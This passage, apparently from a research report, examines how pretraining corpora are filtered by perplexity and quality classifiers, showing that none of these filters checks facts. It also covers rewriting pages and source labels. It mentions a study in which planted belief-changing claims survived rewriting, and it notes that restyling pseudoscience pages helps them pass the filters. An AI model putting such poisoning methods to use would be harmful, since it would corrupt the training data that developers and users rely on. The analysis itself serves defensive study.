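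Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced perplexity with word counts. Their filter looks up how common each token is in the corpus, computes the mean and spread of these values for each passage, and discards passages far from the median on either measure. A passage made almost entirely of rare symbols has an unusual mean, and a list of nouns without "the" or "is" has an unusual spread.

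The comparison used about six billion tokens of Dolma, and each filter kept half. The perplexity filter dropped the text with the highest and lowest perplexity. On 20 tasks, again scored so that guessing gives 0, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 5.78 without filtering, 8.22 with the perplexity filter and 9.20 with the word-count filter. The perplexity filter took 216 hours of GPU time, and the word-count filter took 15 minutes.

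The mean and spread of word frequencies do not depend on word order, so a filter based on them gives the same score to "Methotrexate treats arthritis but water does not" and "Water treats arthritis but methotrexate does not." Yet this filter produced a better model than the perplexity filter did, at least on general tasks. Perplexity does depend on word order, but evidently little of its benefit in this experiment came from that.

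Both filters can also remove unusual but valuable text. On symbolic problems, such as arithmetic, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 13.22, compared with 11.13 after filtering by word counts and 7.91 after filtering by perplexity. Seo and colleagues suggest that filtering removed small amounts of mathematics and code, and warn that technical papers with rare terminology could be removed too.

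Work on code models gives even less reason to trust a fixed perplexity range. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of training samples with their estimated influence on performance in several coding tasks. In some tasks, samples at both ends of the range seemed more useful than those in the middle, which often did best in the web experiments. In another, usefulness rose steadily with perplexity. The differences were small in every task, and the study concludes that perplexity is ineffective for finding the most useful samples.

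### Perplexity and truth

None of these experiments checked whether the discarded pages were false. A few studies have compared perplexity with accuracy more directly, though not with a filter that a corpus builder would use.

*Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposes that perplexity can indicate falsehood when a model is first given relevant evidence about the claim. Given a reliable account of how the body regulates acidity, a model may well assign high perplexity to the detox article. A corpus filter, however, scores the article without any such account. Supplying one for every page would mean finding trustworthy evidence on billions of subjects, which is much harder than computing perplexity.

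Without added evidence, perplexity seems only weakly related to accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) had models write about scientific topics from Wikipedia and rated the texts with FactScore, which estimates how many of a text's individual claims are correct. Low perplexity did not predict a high FactScore. Models fine-tuned with a privacy technique often wrote text with lower perplexity than a model fine-tuned without it, yet their text was less accurate on average. Of these tests, this one is the closest to scientific subject matter, but models wrote all the texts, and none was written to promote a false theory.

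Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, compared the perplexity of true and false celebrity stories that fact-checkers had rated. They measured it with the language model inside a news recommender. Among stories written by people, the true ones had lower perplexity, so a filter favouring low perplexity would have helped a little. But among stories that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 had rewritten, the false ones had lower perplexity.

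The study's design may explain part of that reversal. The models only paraphrased the true stories, but they also rewrote false ones to be more convincing or wrote them from a headline and some source sentences. Perplexity fell as the models had more freedom. The finding is therefore better evidence that machine writing lowers perplexity than that falsehood does.

Results for human writing are also mixed. *This Just In* (2017) found that fake news articles used fewer technical words and repeated themselves more than real ones, which ought to make them easier to predict. The relationship probably varies with the subject and the model that computes the score.

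A fluent but false pseudoscience page should usually pass a filter that favours low perplexity, and it should often score better than correct pages that are informal or technical. This is inferred from how the score works, and how often it happens in a real crawl is unknown. Researchers have tested the trained classifier behind GPT-3's corpus against factuality, but that is a different kind of filter.

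The inference is somewhat firmer for content farms, because their articles are increasingly machine-written and machine writing tends to have low perplexity. A filter that keeps the pages with the lowest perplexity would favour such articles. One that keeps the middle range might discard the most predictable of them, along with other highly predictable text, whether or not they were accurate.

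## Filtering with trained quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns from examples of both good and ordinary text, unlike a perplexity filter, and scores every page in the crawl by which kind it resembles more. Many open corpora now depend on such a classifier, and in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu it discards about nine tenths of the text that reaches it. Which pages it keeps depends on what the developer treats as good text, and in the three best-known designs nobody chose that text by checking its facts.

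### How a classifier learns "quality"

The simplest kind of classifier counts words and short phrases. Each word or phrase f has a weight w, and a page in which it occurs x times gets the score

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ w_f · x_f

and b is a constant. The score always lies between 0 and 1. During training, a program scores an example, compares the result with the right answer (1 for good text, 0 for ordinary text) and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the good examples come from Wikipedia, a phrase such as "was born in" will probably end up with a positive weight and "add to cart" with a negative one.

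Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe what an ideal classifier of this type computes. Given equal numbers of good and ordinary examples, it would score a page x as

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities measure how common such a page is in the good text and on the ordinary web. If a kind of page makes up 2% of the good text and 0.5% of the web, its score is 0.8.

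A classifier can separate false pages about arthritis from true ones only if false pages are rarer in the good text, relative to the web, than true pages are, and if the two differ in something the classifier measures. With Wikipedia as the good text, the first condition probably holds. The second is doubtful for a classifier that counts words, because "alkaline water cures arthritis" and "alkaline water does not cure arthritis" differ mainly in "does not", which is common in good and bad text on every subject. Vocabulary may still help a little, because pages that promise to flush out toxins probably share phrases that encyclopedias avoid, and these would lower their scores. But a careful writer can leave such phrases out.

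### Three designs

| | GPT-3 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text | Wikipedia, books, and pages from popular Reddit links | Instructions with answers, and popular explanations from Reddit | Pages to which Llama 3 gave high grades |
| Ordinary text | Raw Common Crawl | Pages that passed rules like RefinedWeb's | Pages to which Llama 3 gave low grades |
| Input | Words or short phrases | Words and pairs of neighbouring words | A numerical summary of the page |
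| Rule for keeping a page | A random draw that favours high scores | Score in the top 10% | Predicted grade of at least 3 out of 5 |
| Share kept | About 1% of the raw text | 10% of the pages that reach it | Just under 9% of FineWeb's tokens |

For GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, OpenAI built a filter that kept pages at random, with a chance that depended on their score, rather than applying a fixed threshold. A page with score s had a (2 − s)^−9 chance of staying, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. Giving even the lowest-scoring pages a small chance kept some unusual text in the corpus. The process reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

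The classifier's examples of good text were popular or professionally written, but not always accurate. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined open substitutes for OpenAI's unpublished collections. The Reddit collection contains pages linked in posts that received at least three upvotes. Its largest sources are the BBC and the *Guardian*, each with 1.5% of the documents, but the *Daily Mail*, a tabloid, is also in the top ten. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, is among the most common authors in the book collection. He wrote science fiction but also *Dianetics*, which presents a pseudoscientific theory of the mind.

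Li and colleagues trained the DCLM classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely machine-written collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The classifier uses fastText, a program that gives each word and word pair a learned list of numbers, averages these over the page and turns the average into a score. Because of the averaging, one false sentence in a long article hardly changes the score.

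Li and colleagues chose the good examples and the threshold by training seven-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. The task scores below are averages over 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

| Good examples | Pages kept | Task score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
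| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Popular Reddit links | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, links and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |

Wikipedia's editors demand sources, yet its articles worked less well than chatbot answers and forum posts as examples of good text for training the classifier. The MMLU scores are too close to chance to be very informative, but the gap in task scores is large.

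**FineWeb-Edu.** Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 random pages from a 2024 crawl for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5, rather than starting from a ready-made reference corpus. Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a small model to copy the grades. The small model uses an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They left the embedding model unchanged and fitted only a linear formula that predicts Llama's grade from those numbers.

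The classifier was trained on 410,000 of the pages Llama had graded. On the other 50,000, with 3 as the passing grade, it reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision (the share of pages passed by the classifier that Llama had also passed) and recall (the share of pages passed by Llama that the classifier also passed), so the score measures agreement with Llama rather than factual accuracy. Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

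### A test against the reliability of news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the design of GPT-3's quality filter favours accurate sources. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words each from Wikipedia, the book collection and the Reddit links as good text, and 240 million words from a September 2019 crawl as ordinary text. The replica told the two kinds apart 91.7% of the time on text it had not been trained on.

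They then used the filter to score news articles. From an existing list based on Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, they took popular outlets rated high or low for factual reporting. They collected about 9,900 articles from the high-rated outlets and 7,700 from the low-rated ones. If the filter favoured accurate sources, articles from the high-rated outlets should have scored higher. They found no significant difference (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets got high scores.

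The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, the test computes the share of each group that falls below it, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. If the groups had the same distribution, chance would produce a gap at least this large 8.5% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they call a difference significant.

The study was large enough for its non-significant result to be informative. With samples of these sizes, p = 0.085 corresponds to a difference of at most about two percentage points between the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass any given threshold. A threshold that let through half of the articles from reliable outlets would have let through between 48% and 52% of those from unreliable ones, leaving the ratio between the two groups almost unchanged. Two points could matter if the threshold were so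 strict that only a few percent of articles passed.

The rest of the study suggests that the filter responds instead to topic, length and style. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and analysed 10,000 of the opinion pieces in detail. Compared with pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added about nine points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by five. An unreliable political site that publishes long, impersonal articles about elections would do well on all these counts.

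Other human judgements of quality fared little better:

- **English exams:** In 12,100 essays by learners of English, the filter's scores had only a weak correlation with the examiners' (0.12). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on any other question.
- **Literary prizes:** Among winners of the Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction scored well, but poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.
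- **School newspapers:** Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher on average. Each effect was modest. For example, a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees went with a one-point rise in the score.

The news result has limits. The filter was a replica, trained on substitutes for some of OpenAI's collections. The articles were all news, and remedy sellers' pages may differ more in vocabulary from hospital pages than unreliable news does from reliable news. The ratings also describe outlets, and unreliable outlets publish some accurate articles, so the gap between outlets would understate any gap between true and false articles. If half of an unreliable outlet's articles were accurate and scored like those of reliable outlets, a two-point gap between outlets would correspond to a gap of about four points between true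 and false articles, which is still small.

The study tested only one filter, and newer classifiers are trained on different examples. The classifiers for FineWeb-Edu and Dolma 3 are public, so anyone can run the same test on them.

### What an educational rubric rewards

FineWeb-Edu might seem better placed to exclude false science, since a false page is a poor lesson. Llama graded pages according to written instructions, which Penedo and colleagues published. A page collects up to five points:

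1. It contains some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertising.
2. It addresses matters relevant to education, even if it is superficial or badly organised.
3. It is coherent, suitable for educational use, and introduces concepts from school curricula.
4. It is clear and consistent, like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material.
5. It is outstanding for teaching younger pupils, with detailed reasoning and nothing too complex.

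None of the criteria mentions accuracy. The supplement shop's article on alkaline water should get the first two points, since the instructions allow for promotional material. The third point determines whether it enters the corpus. The article is coherent, and acidity and the liver are both school subjects, so Llama's only ground for withholding the point would be that a false page is unsuitable for education. The rheumatologist's hurried post, with its abbreviations and missing words, would be less likely to get the third point. So would the technical note on stomach acid, because Penedo and colleagues designed the grading to favour school-level text over highly technical pages.

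Llama may well give a lower grade to a page whose claims contradict what it has learned, even though the instructions don't ask it to. But the small classifier has to reproduce that grade from a numerical summary of the page, and it may not be able to when a true page and a false one cover the same subject in the same style. The embedding model also reads only 512 tokens at a time, so a 900-word article has to be cut short or split. Altemir Marinas and colleagues found anti-vaccine pages that had passed this classifier at a lower pass mark, so it does not reliably reject even well-known falsehoods.

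A page's style measurably affects its grade. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change the presentation but not the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Average grade, original | Average grade, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
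|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on grades from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on grades from Nemotron-4 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Six percent is a lot for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of the text. A second test used 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average FineWeb-Edu grade rose in every area.

A well-organised page may be better for teaching, so some of the rise could be deserved. The rewriting model may also have changed some of the information despite its instructions. Neither point does much to defend the classifier as a filter for false claims, since better organisation doesn't make a claim true. An operator who wants a pseudoscience page to enter training corpora could cheaply rewrite it in the same way.

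Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to grade 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu instructions, with three students per page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, which suggests that some of the classifier's leniency comes from the Llama grades it was trained on and not from errors in reproducing them. The gap may be smaller on other pages, because the researchers picked those on which rewriting changed the classifier's score most.

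*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus filtered with DCLM's classifier and a second one, which has a different source of bias. Of the 200,000 good examples used to train the second classifier, 190,000 are textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by a language model. The ordinary examples are web pages with low grades for educational value. How-to articles that a content farm generates with a similar model may therefore score very well, whether or not their advice is sound.

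### Why benchmark scores rise

Models trained on text selected by these classifiers score better on standard tests. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering FineWeb down to FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Scores can rise for reasons other than the filter selecting more reliable text.

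Nait Saada and colleagues studied one of these reasons in a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained classifiers using several collections as examples of good text, filtered a large web corpus at different levels of strictness, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. With most collections, including the instruction-and-answer set OpenOrca, stricter filtering steadily improved the models' results on the easier part of the ARC benchmark.

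As the filter became stricter, the models first got better at predicting OpenOrca, then worse. The models trained on the strictest selections predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. This is evidence against the idea that the filter improved the models by finding more text like OpenOrca.

This can happen because the ideal score depends on how much more common a kind of writing is in the good text than on the web. Suppose encyclopedic answers make up 20% of the good text and 10% of the web, while step-by-step science explanations make up 1% of the good text and 0.1% of the web. The answers are twice as common in the good text as on the web, and the explanations are ten times as common. A strict filter therefore keeps the explanations first and may discard the answers, even though they are a fifth of the good text. In effect, it selects text that is unlike the ordinary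 web, so it keeps only part of what the good text contains.

To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the documents in another collection, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by their quality scores. As filtering became stricter, the trained models got steadily better at predicting text in the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting text in the lowest-scoring one. The high-scoring groups were also closer in content to the ARC questions, so the filter had raised ARC results by making the training text more like the test.

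They also proposed a stricter test of whether a selection is better. If clean text teaches a model more, a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This mostly held when they created dirty text by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold consistently when a classifier had ranked the text as better or worse. They concluded that the classifiers capture a limited kind of quality, close to similarity of style or subject. Most of these models were very small, and the study did not measure whether any text was true, but the results give a good reason not to treat a higher exam score as evidence of fewer false claims.

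Li and colleagues found that keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links, lowered the average task score from 27.5 to 26.1. They also found that replacing a third of DCLM-Baseline with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same change improved models trained on less strictly filtered corpora. A developer who chooses filters by these scores has little incentive to favour credible sources.

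The tests don't even rank the corpora consistently. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, reports that training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results than DCLM on MMLU, ARC and another science test, but worse results on two tests of common sense. The developers therefore mixed the two, using 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. But when Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM scored 50.8% on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The two teams trained different models and presumably also posed the questions differently.

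### Several scores and thresholds by topic

A single score also narrows the range of subjects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that the three largest of 26 subject areas make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu. Their own two-trillion-token corpus, built at the Chinese company Meituan, uses nine scores instead: writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. GPT-4o graded 500,000 pages on each, and a 300-million-parameter model learned to predict those grades.

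The team first loosened the usual rules on form, because limits on symbols and page length were removing technical text. Those rules no longer apply to pages on mathematics, science and code, so the note on stomach acid would be more likely to be kept. The new rules kept 87.3% of pages, while the old ones kept 32.6%.

Next, the pipeline deletes any page that scores below the minimum for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, however high its other scores are. This step removed about a third of the remaining pages, mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and other defects of form. Li, Zhou and colleagues state that factual errors were not the main reason for rejection. A fluent article on alkaline water would probably pass, while the rheumatologist's post might still fail on writing.

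After removing duplicates, the pipeline adds up the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and drops pages with a total of one or less. It then samples the remaining pages with weights based 60% on this total and 40% on how unusual the page is. Because the scores are added, a high score for helpfulness can make up for a low score for reasoning. GPT-4o may have given pages with obvious errors lower knowledge scores, but none of the nine scores specifically measures accuracy.

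A model with three billion parameters averaged 48.1% on ten tests when trained on CuraWeb and 46.3% when trained on DCLM, the best of the other corpora. The final sampling made health the largest subject in CuraWeb, at 9.1% of the corpus. This can help a model answer medical questions if the health pages are sound, but it increases the harm if a filter favours fluent false pages.

CuraWeb's use of separate minimum scores would work well for accuracy. The CORTEX pipeline combines accuracy with other qualities in one overall grade, so good prose can offset a doubtful claim. A separate minimum for accuracy would prevent this.

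Other developers have combined a single quality score with labels for the kind of page. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applies the FineWeb-Edu scale to Romanian pages and records their topic, format and educational level. In Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, a classifier first assigns each page a topic, and the page must then reach the quality threshold for that topic.

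Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages on science and 1,000 on fitness, and the classifier tends to give science higher scores. A single threshold might keep 300 science pages and 20 fitness pages, while a separate threshold for each topic could keep 160 of each. The corpus would then cover fitness much better, but if one in ten of the high-scoring fitness pages promoted a false remedy, the number of such pages would rise from 2 to 16. Separate thresholds correct the classifier's bias toward certain subjects, but they still select pages within each topic by the same score, so they don't help separate sound fitness pages from false ones.

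### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style and train on the new versions, which are a form of synthetic data (training text written by a model). Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, for example, includes rewritten pages. Rewriting fixes the faults that most filters screen for, such as bad grammar, clutter and poor organisation, but it doesn't necessarily correct false claims.

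Suppose a shop's page reads, "I've been drinking our Alka-Plus for six weeks and my knees feel AMAZING!! It flushes out the toxins that cause arthritis. Order below." A rewriting model might produce, "Alkaline water helps to remove the toxins that cause arthritis. Users report less knee pain after about six weeks." The rewrite keeps the false claim, but a reader can no longer tell that the writer was selling the water or that the evidence was one person's experience. This example is invented, and how often real rewrites remove such cues is a separate question from how often they keep the false claim.

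In their work on planted text, Graf and colleagues measured how many claims survived rewriting by a model. Rewriting removed crude attacks, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. In the study's training experiments, claims of this kind were that one brand was better than another, for instance that Citroën cars are more comfortable than Renaults. A rewriting model is unlikely to correct such a claim. It might correct or soften a well-known medical myth more often, so the survival rate for pseudoscience could be lower. An obscure false remedy is probably closer to the brand claims, since the model may have no information that contradicts it.

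The rise in grades that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured suggests that more false pages will pass the filter if a developer rewrites pages before filtering them. If the developer filters first, rewriting can only polish the false pages that the filter missed. Making several versions of each page would also repeat its claims in different words, and deduplication that looks for shared runs of words would miss most of these repeats. A developer who stores the original address with each version can at least trace a claim back to the shop that made it.

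## What junk text costs a model and what source labels recover

Junk text that gets past the filters can take up training that the model needed for useful facts, and it can teach the model false claims. A pointless but accurate article about lawnmowers only wastes training, while an article claiming that alkaline water cures arthritis may also teach the model something false.

In one experiment, junk in the training text cut a model's stored useful knowledge by a factor of 20. In another, large models trained on an unfiltered web crawl ended up better than models trained on filtered text. Both results can be right, because junk does the most harm when a model is small, sees each useful fact rarely and can't distinguish junk from useful text. A source label (a web address or site name placed before each document) can help a model make that distinction. Labels have made pretraining more efficient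 in several studies, but none of those studies tested whether they make a model give more weight to reliable sources.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people, so the researchers knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. These details have about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one person's details takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or about 47.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

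For N people and a model with P parameters, the knowledge stored per parameter is

R = N · [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The model's average loss is p₁ on a whole name and p₂ on a whole set of details. The second term is zero for a model that assigns equal probability to every combination (e^p₂ = S₀) and 47.6 for one that predicts every detail with certainty (p₂ = 0). Only tokens that state facts count towards p₂, since stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" contain no information about the person.

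When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, R peaked at about 2 bits per parameter for models from one million to 500 million parameters. With 100 appearances per fact, the peak was about 1 bit. The estimate depends on the method, and *How much can language models memorize?* puts the capacity of similar models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

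Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. There were so many that the model saw most of them once or never. Each useful biography still appeared 100 times, so training was eight times as long. The junk was not false and did not contradict the useful text.

| Junk (seven eighths of tokens) | Views of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 views and no junk |
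|---|---|---|
| 100 million other people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million other people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 other people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

Longer training recovered most of the loss, so the junk seems mainly to have slowed learning. But the run with 1,000 views took 80 times as long as the run without junk and still stored less. Without junk, 1,000 views would have given about 2 bits per parameter instead of roughly 0.8.

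Repetitive junk did no damage. A content farm that publishes the same gardening advice in a hundred wordings may therefore use little of a model's capacity, while a farm that invents a new first-hand story for every article may use a lot. Thousands of pages repeating that alkaline water cures arthritis would likewise use little capacity, even though repetition makes a model more likely to learn the claim.

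The marked text in the last two rows began with a special token. Nothing indicated that this token meant "useful", and marking the junk instead worked as well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a site's name before every web page would have a similar effect, but they didn't test this on real pages.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which text gives the best model when computing power is unlimited. They trained models with between 15 million and seven billion parameters on their random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on the five filtered versions of it. They allowed each model many passes over its text. They judged the models mainly by average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts.

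As computing power increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice of training data to the best. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point sooner. For the smallest model, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens.

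Filtering left very little text, about 14 million tokens with the full DCLM pipeline and 87 million with the RefinedWeb rules. A large model soon learns all it can from so little text, and the unfiltered sample contains the same text plus several hundred million other tokens. The experiment therefore partly shows that new low-quality text can be better than another pass over good text. Mohri and colleagues chose this situation deliberately. They argue that the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline are already fewer than a trillion-parameter model could use.

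They also added artificial junk to the sample, either random strings built from 10,000 made-up words or real pages with their words shuffled. Either kind made the 15-million-parameter model worse. But a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the original text two to one. With eight times as many shuffled pages as original text, it was still catching up when training ended. Shuffled pages keep some information, since "France" and "Paris" still occur together. Random strings don't, but they did less harm as models grew.

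The one lasting loss from the shuffled pages was that the model got worse at predicting the first token of a document, because no earlier text indicated whether the page was shuffled.

A billion-parameter model did better with unfiltered text than with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of two billion tokens, and ten over one of ten billion. An 80-million-parameter model reached this crossover on the smallest sample but never on the largest. Mohri and colleagues fitted a trend to such crossover points and extended it to the 240-trillion-token crawl.

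The usual estimate for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. The fitted trend puts the crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest current pretraining runs. The paper's totals were similar under two different assumptions, 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the text. At 10³⁰ operations, the 600-token assumption implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes over the crawl, while the four-pass assumption implies 170 trillion parameters.

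The trend fits the measured points closely, but training a billion-parameter model for ten passes over the ten-billion-token sample takes only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The projection extends to more than a billion times that amount. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important until that much computing power is available. The projection also compares the crawl only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, so it doesn't predict when unfiltered text would beat text selected by a strict classifier such as DCLM's.

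### Why both results can hold

A simple mathematical model from the same study shows why size matters. A linear predictor has to learn several unrelated tasks, and its rank r limits how many patterns it can represent. The lowest error it can reach is

error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where each σ² measures how much one pattern contributes to the predictions, in descending order. If the rank is high enough for every pattern, junk tasks do no harm. A smaller predictor drops the patterns that contribute least, which may well be useful ones. By analogy, a small language model might learn the layout of online menus at the expense of a rare fact about methotrexate.

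The 20-fold loss applies to facts that appeared 100 times in training, and it shrank quickly with more exposures. The models in the filtering experiments could train on the same text repeatedly, which gave them those extra exposures.

The types of junk also differ. A model can recognise random strings or shuffled words after reading a few of them, and a large model can perhaps process such text separately. The junk biographies used the same sentence patterns as the useful ones, so a model couldn't tell them apart by style. The special token let it do so, and the useful knowledge it stored rose from 5% to 50% of the junk-free level. Removing the junk biographies would have lost no useful facts, because they contained nothing about the people in the useful ones, but a web filter that discards 98% of a crawl also discards useful facts.

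Finally, the two studies measured different things. An average loss can hide poor prediction of rare facts. If one token in a hundred carries a rare fact and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.01. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise raised prediction loss by much less than its share of the text, but could still hurt performance on other tasks.

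Loss on ordinary web text also doesn't measure truthfulness. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They base their confidence that the crawl contains little such text on the brief check against exam answers. A bigger model would have room for more useful facts, but the extra room wouldn't correct the false one.

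Some offensive text may be worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from the message board 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. Moderate additions raised scores on MMLU, and larger ones kept improving the models' ability to detect toxic language. The models produced more toxic text by default, but this became easier to suppress by adjusting their internal activity.

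Training on pseudoscience might likewise help a model recognise it, but the analogy is weak because false claims, unlike most insults, often can't be identified from their wording.

### Labelling pages with their source

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested source labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Their method, MeCo, places a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training. The model can use the label to predict the text, but it isn't trained to predict the label. The last 10% of training uses unlabelled documents so that the model also works without labels.

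A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, averaged 56.7% on ten tests when all but the final stretch of its training text carried source labels, and 55.7% when none of it did. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the text needed by a third. Labels also helped models ranging from 600 million to eight billion parameters, and models trained on C4 or RefinedWeb. The final stretch had to be unlabelled, because a model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

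The improvement did not appear in the loss, since perplexity was nearly the same with labels (13.3) as without (13.2). An experiment that measured only loss, as the main filtering comparison did, would not have detected it.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each site's domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The average was again 56.7%. The model therefore needed only a label showing which pages came from the same site, not a recognisable name such as "Wikipedia". Short descriptions of each page's topic, written by a language model, worked almost as well (56.6%), so a useful label doesn't have to identify a source.

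Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and mixed in unlabelled documents (10%) throughout training instead of saving them for the end. A model trained on documents that began with their full web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match the score of a model trained without labels on 100 billion. Coarse quality scores and broad topic labels did not produce this speed-up.

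In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same set-up, more detailed versions of those labels did help. These are average scores over nine tests:

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| The rest of the address after the domain | 46.9% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
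| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

The 40% saving in tokens corresponds to a final gap of only one point, because scores rise slowly late in training. The domain name alone produced about half of that gain. The rest of an address often summarises the page, so part of the benefit of a full address has little to do with the source. Combining the address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but brought no lasting improvement.

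The evidence for these gains is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that a model trained with MeCo's recipe scored 46.7%, the same as with ordinary training. The paper points to differences in data, models and test software. Its own gain from web addresses was 1.1 points when each test question came with five worked examples, but only 0.2 points without them.

Developers have nevertheless begun to use labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training documents each began with a label giving the document's type, language, domain and source. Its developers expected the labels to speed up learning.

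### When the prompt has no label

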